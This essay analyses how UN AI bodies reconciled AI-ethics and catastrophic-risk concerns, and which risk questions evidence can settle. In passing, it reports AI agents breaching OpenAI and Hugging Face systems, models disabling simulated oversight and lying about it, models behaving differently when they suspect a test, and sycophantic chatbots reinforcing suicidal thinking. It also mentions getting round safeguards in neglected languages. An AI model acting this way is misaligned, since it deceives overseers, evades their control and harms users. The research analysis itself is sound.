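Bengio's team left bias and privacy out of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expecting a new UN scientific panel to cover a wider range of subjects. By then the UN had spent more than two years trying to deal with AI's present harms and possible catastrophes in a single process. That process began with an advisory body, which worked from 2023 to 2024, and continued with the scientific panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. In both groups, people with very different worries about AI had to agree on a text.

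### An advisory body with both camps in it

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, formed the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish government minister for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

The members included rivals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for much of the research on existential risk from AI. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, studies racist and sexist material in the data that companies use to train AI. Other members included Alondra Nelson, who also advises on the International AI Safety Report, and Zeng Yi, who signed the Ditchley statement.

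The UN AI Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Between the two, it consulted more than 2,000 people and received about 250 written submissions.

The advisory body avoided ranking the risks. In its interim report, it called it futile to draw up a complete list because the technology changes so quickly. It proposed sorting risks by who or what is vulnerable to them, such as individuals, societies, economies or the environment. Both camps can accept this scheme because it covers both a welfare claimant rejected by a faulty program and a society that loses control of its AI, without requiring anyone to decide which deserves more attention. The scheme therefore gives little help to a government that has to make that decision on a limited budget.

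The members handled a dispute over institutions in a similar way. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an international agency with inspection and enforcement powers, but they did not recommend one. Someone who expects a catastrophe and a sceptic could both sign this, because they could still disagree about whether the condition would be met.

In August 2024, the advisory body also polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Rating each kind of harm separately, 78% were worried about damage to the information people rely on, 75% about use by states in armed conflict, 72% about malicious use by others, and 67% about discrimination.

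These figures are a poor guide to which camp has more support. Respondents did not have to choose between harms, and someone who fears losing control of AI in ten years could truthfully report little concern about the next 18 months. The organisers also recruited many respondents through the UN's networks. They ran the poll only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed.

The final report also does not show what its members learned from each other. The UN AI Advisory Body described the text as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point, so Tallinn and Birhane could both put their names to it without either accepting anything the other had said.

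### How the UN chose forty experts

The advisory body's first recommendation was an international scientific panel. Governments promised to create one in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose channel for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, although four of its members work mainly for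 one.

Under the resolution, experts applied through an open call, Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two of the 40 could share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

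This objection was about who should make decisions on AI, a policy core belief, and better evidence from the panel would not answer it. Two Americans joined the panel anyway, because members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

The 40 members come from 37 countries. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, some specialise in the core technology, others in its applications and safety, and others in policy and ethics. Sonia Livingstone studies children's lives online, Aleksandra Korolova tests algorithms for discrimination, and Vukosi Marivate builds language technology for African languages. Bengio is the best-known panel member from the catastrophic-risk camp.

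Ressa co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news site, and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression. Her main concern has been the effect of disinformation on democracy. The panel she leads with Bengio looks like a direct test of whether people with different worries about AI can learn from each other.

Ressa and Bengio already agreed on a good deal before they served together on the panel. In September 2025, months before the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. The call, which Bengio signed, warned of disinformation and of losing control of AI. Bengio had also written about AI's threat to democracy in 2023. Ressa's statement that the risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high", quoted in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), is therefore weak evidence that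 serving with Bengio changed her mind.

### What the seven domains separate

The panel first met on March 3, 2026, and published its preliminary report on July 1. Members held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online. Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The text shows signs of haste. For example, the summary measures the share of jobs that are new from 1945, but the chapter on the economy uses 1940.

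The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divided its findings into seven domains.

| Domain | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Science, advances and trajectories | How AI works, how fast it is improving, and whether tests can keep up |
| Societal applications | Science, health care, education and farming |
| Economic implications | Productivity, jobs, and who gains |
| Security, systems and environment | Cyberattacks, AI that pursues the wrong goals, energy use and waste |
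| Human rights, information and democracy | Disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and concentrated power |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Neglected languages, AI companions and images of child sexual abuse |
| Management, governance and reliability | Testing, human oversight, and whether rules work |

This division mostly separates the camps' concerns. Loss of control comes under security and discrimination mainly under human rights and culture, so a reader who cares about only one of them can skip the other.

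The panel does connect them in a few places. The security chapter names bias, deception by AI, sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and loss of control as prominent alignment risks, meaning cases where an AI system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. By this definition, a hiring program that marks women down and an agent that resists being shut down have the same kind of fault. That could be the start of a single causal account, but the chapter does not explain how bias arises or whether the same methods would reduce both problems.

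Sycophancy offers a better link. The panel explains that people prefer responses that agree with them, and that chatbots rewarded for validation have reinforced paranoid and suicidal thinking in vulnerable users. People who fear losing control of AI have long warned that a system trained to win approval may learn to win it by the wrong means, and here that has already hurt people. But the panel does not connect sycophancy to deception or loss of control, which it discusses elsewhere.

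Language is the clearest causal link between the camps' concerns. AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages for which developers have little training data. The panel adds that poorer countries are less able to withstand misuse of AI. An attacker may be able to get around a safeguard by switching to a neglected language, so even someone who worries only about misuse has a reason to care about these languages. This links a secondary belief about safeguards to a core concern about fairness, which gives the two camps a reason to learn from each other.

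The panel could have built a broader account around the concentration of AI development in a few companies. It points out that private firms decide which safeguards to use and when to release a model, and that outsiders depend largely on the developers' goodwill for assurance that models are safe. These companies also gain economic and political power. The panel lists high prices, threats to democracy and dependence in poorer countries as problems that concentration causes, but it leaves out loss of control.

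The report mostly lists catastrophic and present harms side by side. That is understandable, since 40 people wrote it in weeks. A list lets each specialist contribute a section, whereas a joint account would require specialists in different fields to examine each other's reasoning.

### Disagreement without names

The General Assembly asked the panel to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The members describe their report as a "broad consensus" and, like the advisory body before them, affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with it. Both groups presumably meant "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". The report has no signed dissents, so readers can't tell which members doubted which parts of it.

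In a United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa says the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She describes the result as "the minimum we all agree on", and as the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. The text shows what all the members could accept, but not whether they already accepted it before they met.

Ressa also told reporters she was most surprised that "the hardest part was not the differences between nations." She explained that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. She did not say what the hardest part was. Her remark fits the evidence from the international dialogues that nationality is a poor guide to what scientists believe about AI.

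She did say she had "learned a ton" about how few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and that Leslie Teo, an economist on the panel, had taken her through the forecasts of AI's economic effects. This is policy-oriented learning in the broad sense. But the facts about chips supported what she already believed about concentrated power, and she did not mention giving up any belief.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports disagreement most fully in economics. Employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish studies found almost no effect. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten. The panel notes that in one large survey of economists and other experts, most of the disagreement was about what AI would do to the economy at a given rate of progress, rather than about how fast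 AI would progress.

At the launch, however, Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have a different picture of where AI will go. That is nearly the opposite of what the survey found, though he may have had other economists in mind. If the survey is right, better forecasts of AI progress would settle only a small part of the economists' dispute.

The panel also listed seven examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The examples include jobs, the environment, and the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control, one of the questions about AI that most divide experts, is not among the seven.

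The General Assembly barred the scientific panel from studying military uses of AI, even though armed conflict had been one of the biggest worries in the advisory body's poll.

The panel's text also relies partly on the International AI Safety Report, which it cites for its definition of alignment problems, the evidence dilemma and several other points. Bengio chaired that report too. A warning that appears in both documents therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

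Bengio said the panel makes no recommendations because truth gets distorted when people mix it with what they want. Political discussion takes place in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN meeting of governments. This separation keeps many conflicts over policy core beliefs out of the panel's work, which should make learning easier, but it is incomplete. In the chapter on human rights and democracy, the members wrote that the most urgent governance change is to regulate the machinery of persuasion and not just what it produces. Ressa called this the strongest directional claim in the report. In the chapter on security, the members wrote only that coordinated international action on shared standards could reduce the risks.

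### The September brief on loss of control

On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, a short assessment of a single subject. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's official summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

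The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It concluded that more capable systems with the wrong goals can become better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The companies stopped this incident, but the panel did not take that as assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents.

The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also made no recommendations, although it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. Unlike the July report, the brief states plainly that some experts think AI could plausibly marginalise or destroy humanity, that others think this highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. But the panel attributes these views to experts in general and does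 not say how its own members divide.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could result from three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

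This comes closer to a joint causal account than anything in the July report, because a company's carelessness about security is part of the environment. It also shows why the camps can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about its cause. If all three conditions were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the breach, so one person can blame the way developers train AI and another can blame poor security without disputing the other's evidence. The panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but called the problem with training methods the more serious concern.

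It is unclear how far members known for other concerns supported this emphasis. The panel issued the brief in its own name, but the press release quotes only Bengio and Qinghua Lu, who works on AI safety and responsible AI. It does not quote Ressa or any of the specialists in discrimination, languages or children's rights. Those members may have backed the brief enthusiastically or left the subject to colleagues who knew it better.

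The brief is good evidence that an event can change what a panel publishes. In July, the members mostly cited laboratory tests as evidence of the danger of losing control. In September they could cite a real case, which gave anyone who had doubted that such behaviour would occur outside a laboratory a reason to reconsider, even if they had never spoken to Bengio.

### Critics of the definition and the brief

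Two weeks after the July report, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who make it. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", wording that Salvaggio compared with earlier official definitions.

| Definition | Who sets the system's objectives | Does it describe autonomy as designed? |
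|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Objectives not mentioned | No |

Salvaggio traces the panel's wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which draws attention to what a system can do and away from who built it to do that. Salvaggio thinks this also helps the industry, because warnings about a terrifyingly powerful product work as free advertising.

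The comparison is useful, but it only weakly supports the charge against Bengio. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, long before the panel existed, so the trend has other causes. The panel members also wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and Salvaggio praises their statement that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. At the launch, Bengio said that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives".

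Still, the members' wording does have the problem Salvaggio describes. They wrote, for example, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which leaves out that companies chose how to train them. A legislator who relied on that sentence might look for a flaw in the chatbot and overlook the business model behind it.

A note in the September brief may answer this criticism. It says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". If the members added the note because of critics like Salvaggio, it would be a small example of learning from the other side. But the July report already contained the same idea, so they may have written the note for their own reasons.

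In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces its rules weakly. They also object that the brief describes the agents in human terms despite its disclaimer, for instance by comparing their written reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the earlier advisory body.

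Tucker and colleagues think governments already have sufficient grounds to act, because they can hold companies liable without accepting a contested story about catastrophe. Liability could be a basis for agreement between the camps, since experts who worry about catastrophe can support it too. But the panel pointed out that liability for advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. The technical question would also remain, because a court can hardly decide what reasonable care requires without knowing how training produces this kind of behaviour.

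The dispute over describing AI in human terms may be easier to narrow. Tucker and colleagues warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a sign of intention. Researchers can accept this warning and still test whether the reasoning predicts what the agent does next. The answer would be a secondary belief about a monitoring method, so neither side would have to change its view of whether machines have minds.

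### Credibility and legitimacy

Oweke worries about the panel's relationship with governments. Scientists need independence from governments to produce credible findings, but governments are more likely to use findings from a body they consider responsive and representative. The IPCC manages this tension by letting governments approve its summaries, which causes long delays. The UN panel reports every year, and no government or UN office approves its text.

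Oweke also says that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles, and that the resolution did not set out how the panel would decide its rules of procedure. He adds that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Yet it was a thematic brief that drew a great deal of political attention to the panel's most contested subject. The brief, on the summer's incident, came out in an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI.

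According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel's members on content.

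*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) raises further doubts about the panel, reporting that it has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties make it easier for opponents to dismiss the panel's findings without reading them, although they do not show that any finding is wrong.

Government delegates may be learning more than the panel's members are. The General Assembly met informally on June 19 for a briefing on the panel, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Bengio said that delegates asked many questions about concentrated power and about the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. However, many governments already had strong views on these subjects, and the questions alone do not show that anyone's views changed.

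The next annual report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. It will be easier to interpret than a new edition of the IPCC's reports or the International AI Safety Report because panel members serve for three years, so most of the authors should be the same. If the findings on loss of control or discrimination change, turnover among the authors will not be the main explanation.

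## Which AI risk questions shared evidence can settle

Some questions about AI risk are much easier to study than others, and the framework predicts that rivals will learn more from each other about the easier ones. That prediction comes from the framework's third hypothesis, on accepted data, and its fourth, on natural systems. Weible and Nohrstedt report that the fourth hypothesis was one of the two that researchers had tested least.

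The five questions below come up in most of the forums, and they differ in what researchers can measure and in who might react to being studied.

| Question | What researchers measure | Possible experiments | Who may act strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Break-ins to test systems, flaws found in real software, reported attacks | Give several models the same target | Attackers and defenders |
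| Help with biological weapons | Knowledge, and novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks | Randomised trials with and without AI | Would-be attackers |
| Discrimination by deployed systems | Decisions and error rates for different groups | Submit applications that differ only in the name | Companies using the system |
| Effects on jobs | Employment, pay and hiring in exposed occupations | Trials in single workplaces | Employers, workers and governments |
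| Loss of control | Deception, autonomy and test recognition in the laboratory | Simulated chances to evade oversight | The models themselves |

### Cyber misuse

Researchers can put a model on an isolated network, tell it to break in and record how far it gets. People who doubt the result can often repeat the test.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. According to a LessWrong post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called this a marketing stunt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two disputed abilities, finding flaws in software and writing exploits that take advantage of them. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was roughly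 seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). Part of the disagreement came from how the models had been measured. Some sceptics had compared a rival model with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several older benchmarks had become so easy that a better model could hardly score higher.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got only one minor flaw from the search. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that about 30% of the flaws reported by Mythos and two other models were false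 alarms, though the rate fell as it gave the models more information about its products (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Researchers could settle much of this by giving old and new models the same code and budget.

Government tests help because sceptics distrust the developer's own results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in two years the best models had gone from barely completing beginners' tasks to carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Such attacks would take a human professional days.

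How attackers use these abilities is harder to establish because they hide their methods and defenders adapt, so two experts can accept the same benchmark score and still disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster or larger, and that better detection might explain some of the recorded increase. In June 2026, the cybersecurity chiefs of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Yildirim, 2026, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*). In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) accuses influential commentators of using reports of cyberattacks to support the stories they already tell about AI.

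### Help with biological weapons

At the first Senate forum, Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg disagreed about whether an AI model gave more help with a biological weapon than the internet did. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since run the kind of experiment that could test such claims. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use leading AI models as well, with the models' safety filters turned off.

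In the trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. However, the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

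Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer than when they worked in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from experience.

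Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation for the laboratory result. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reread the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, Hong's team had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 of them used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models, as well as inexperience, seems to have held people back. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

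This does not show that novices would succeed with 2026 models; that would take another trial. Still, people with opposing views are arguing about the same experiment, and they can say what result would count against them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lab inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. A sceptic could reply that success at a harmless task is little evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing that directly, and governments keep much of the relevant data secret.

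### Discrimination by deployed systems

Auditors can test a hiring program for bias by sending it pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, or by comparing its errors across groups. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe can accept the results without giving up any core belief. Such tests established long ago that some deployed systems treat groups differently. How common this is remains uncertain, partly because auditors often need records that companies hold. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so that edition added no evidence on the question.

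Even with complete records, people may disagree about which differences are unfair. Suppose a lender's program flags applicants who seem likely to default. In each of two groups, 80% of the people it flags would default, as would 20% of those it clears. But overall, 50 out of 100 people in group A would default, compared with 32 out of 100 in group B.

| | Flagged | Flagged but would repay | All who would repay | Reliable borrowers flagged |
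|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Group B | 20 | 4 | 68 | 6% |

Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, but a reliable borrower in group A is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. When default rates differ and some flags are wrong, the lender can't make flags and clearances equally accurate in both groups and also flag the same share of reliable borrowers in each. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica had this kind of dispute with the maker of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. More data would not have settled which definition of fairness the courts should use.

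### Effects on jobs

Economists have good employment statistics, and people with very different views of AI use them. But it is hard to tell which changes in employment AI caused. Many studies rely on "exposure", which measures whether AI could do or help with a job's tasks, not whether an employer uses it. The UN panel reported a fall in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs but almost no effect in Denmark. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, also report that a national US study found no link between AI and overall employment, and that jobs for older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

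Workplace experiments can show how AI affects productivity, and most find gains of 15–30%. But the same gain can create or destroy jobs, depending on demand. If AI makes 100 translators 25% more productive and demand stays the same, their employer needs only 80 of them. If lower prices raise demand by 50%, it needs 120. Researchers can randomly give AI to some of the translators, but they can't run a trial on the whole economy to see what happens to demand.

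Current data also can't settle the larger argument about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

### Loss of control

Researchers can study only parts of this question, such as whether models can or tend to undermine human control. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. These tests show that models can behave this way. A sceptic can say that the researchers' instructions produced the behaviour, while a worried expert can answer that ordinary users might give similar instructions.

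The 2026 breach that the UN panel examined in its brief gave both sides evidence from outside the laboratory, but they still interpret it differently. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a summary of a magazine column, reports that the columnists cited security experts who blamed OpenAI's carelessness more than the models' autonomy. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses predictions of extinction because nobody has produced evidence for them. Direct evidence of extinction can't exist in advance, but researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, which bears on Jones's related complaint that there is no evidence of AI improving itself.

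### Why AI tests make poor shared evidence

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced this suspicion in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. It also describes an experiment where OpenAI trained models not to scheme. The trained models acted in secret less often but became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

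*SayDo* (2026) gives an idea of the possible size of the error. In tests of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. Suppose suspicion caused the whole difference. If the model suspected a test 20% of the time, researchers would measure an unsafe rate of

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%,

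which is close to the 39% they should expect in real use. If it suspected a test 80% of the time, they would measure only 27%. But suspicion may also be more common in episodes where the danger is obvious, and it does not always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and carried out the hazardous instruction.

Researchers don't need a company's permission to study evaluation awareness in open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 such models. Among other things, the experiments examined whether models recognise a test or only react to its format. Until researchers can tell these apart, worried experts have a reason to distrust reassuring results, and sceptics can dismiss alarming ones as products of an artificial setup.

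Developers also hold much of the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Publishing their conversations with Claude might help someone make a weapon, but sceptics who can't read them have to take the company's word for how serious the danger was.

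Results go out of date quickly too. The laboratory trial in biology ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. By the time of the November reanalysis, newer models had overcome some of the failures it described. Tests can become obsolete even faster. Anthropic said that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it came out, and two harder ones appeared within weeks. The evidence dilemma applies here because a government that waits for a thorough study may get results about models that few people still use.

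Models may act strategically during an experiment, which also blurs the framework's line between natural and social systems. How much this matters depends on the question. A model can hide its hacking ability by failing on purpose, but it can't fake a successful break-in, so a success is convincing evidence of that ability. For loss of control, researchers want to know whether a model would deceive its overseers, but a model that is good at deception might appear honest in the test.

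### What people disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (first released December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast to look for the source of these disputes. They used two language models to break guests' arguments into premises and a third to combine the results. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair resolved all their others.

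In the debate on existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. In the debate on jobs, 48% were about forecasts. Values mattered more in a third debate, on AI and human relationships, where people disagreed about what counts as genuine connection.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts.

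The study covers only the guests of one podcast, which tends towards science and technology, and only the reasons they gave in public. People often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 43% of the value judgements. Human reviewers approved 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. The method compares people only within a topic, so it can't detect a dispute over whether extinction or discrimination deserves more attention. A conflict of values between the camps would be most likely to appear in that dispute.

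Koçak and colleagues think that evidence can narrow disputes over forecasts and causes, which is true in principle, but some factual disputes may still be intractable. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, and waiting is a poor test if the event would be irreversible. People with different causal models also disagree about which evidence is relevant. LeCun draws on the history of technology, in which people have developed countermeasures to new dangers. Yampolskiy thinks we can learn little from this record about a danger that allows no second chance. Likewise, even the best crux from the 2023 project was expected to narrow disagreement only slightly.

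### Can there be too much certainty?

Research on collaboration complicates the third hypothesis. Koebele draws on the aquaculture study by Leach and colleagues to argue that high scientific certainty can impede learning because it leaves participants little to deliberate about. When the science is unsettled, they have a reason to pool what they know and develop a shared understanding of the problem.

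The two ideas are compatible if learning peaks somewhere in the middle. Let *T* stand for tractability on a scale from 0 to 1. If evidence becomes more persuasive in proportion to *T*, while the amount left to learn shrinks in proportion to 1 − *T*, then

learning ∝ *T*(1 − *T*),

which is highest when *T* is one half. This is only an illustration, because tractability has no agreed unit. The evidence from aquaculture is also indirect, because it does not measure what people learned from rivals.

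Still, the argument fits AI. Experts have little left to discuss about whether Mythos Preview was good at writing exploits, and they share too little evidence to get far on the probability of human extinction. They have more to gain from discussing questions in between, such as why novices failed in the laboratory or how many software flaws a new model finds on the same budget.

### The five questions ranked

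1. Cyber misuse offers the best prospect. Researchers can repeat a test whenever a new model appears, and a successful break-in is hard to dispute. Important secondary questions remain open, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.
2. Help with biological weapons comes a close second. Rivals already argue about the same randomised trial, and a repeat with newer models could prove either side wrong. It ranks lower because trials take months and can use only harmless substitutes for a weapon.
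3. Discrimination is at least as easy to measure, but the two camps disagree less about whether it happens than about how much priority it deserves. The best opportunity for learning is probably in technical overlaps, such as safeguards that work worse in some languages.
4. Effects on jobs will become clearer as employment data accumulate, so economists may gradually change their minds. A forum can do little to speed this up, because the main dispute is about what much more capable AI would do to the economy.
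5. Loss of control offers the worst prospect. Rivals could still learn about narrower matters, such as whether a particular monitoring method catches deception, but neither side has to accept that the answer changes the overall risk.

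## Whether the dispute between the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps is too intense for learning

Even with good evidence, rivals don't learn from each other if they are too hostile to listen or never read each other's work. The framework's first hypothesis is that rivals learn most at a moderate level of conflict. Public arguments between the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps suggest that their conflict is well past that level. Their research papers suggest the opposite problem, because most authors in each field never discuss the other field's positions.

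### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others. They asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reprinted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). They also raised the loss of jobs.

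The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and some of the researchers objected within days. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper with Gebru and Bender on the dangers of language models. Mitchell said that the letter's priorities served FLI's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

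Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut made a different objection. She had argued in her research that present-day AI could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and so could make a catastrophe more likely without reaching human-level intelligence. Under the framework, there is more hope of learning from this kind of disagreement because it concerns a particular cause. Someone who fears extinction could accept the point and start studying today's systems without becoming any less afraid.

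Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among the harms that deserve work, and calls the challenges "not mutually exclusive". It also cites FLI's support for the EU AI Act and for action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. But Mitchell's complaint was about priorities, and an organisation can care about both kinds of risk while campaigning mainly about one.

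Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the ethics camp's case in the *Scientific American* article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography are the real threat from AI, and that hype about the end of humanity surrounds many AI companies. *Nature*'s editors similarly wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in a 2024 reply, *Big bang, low bar*).

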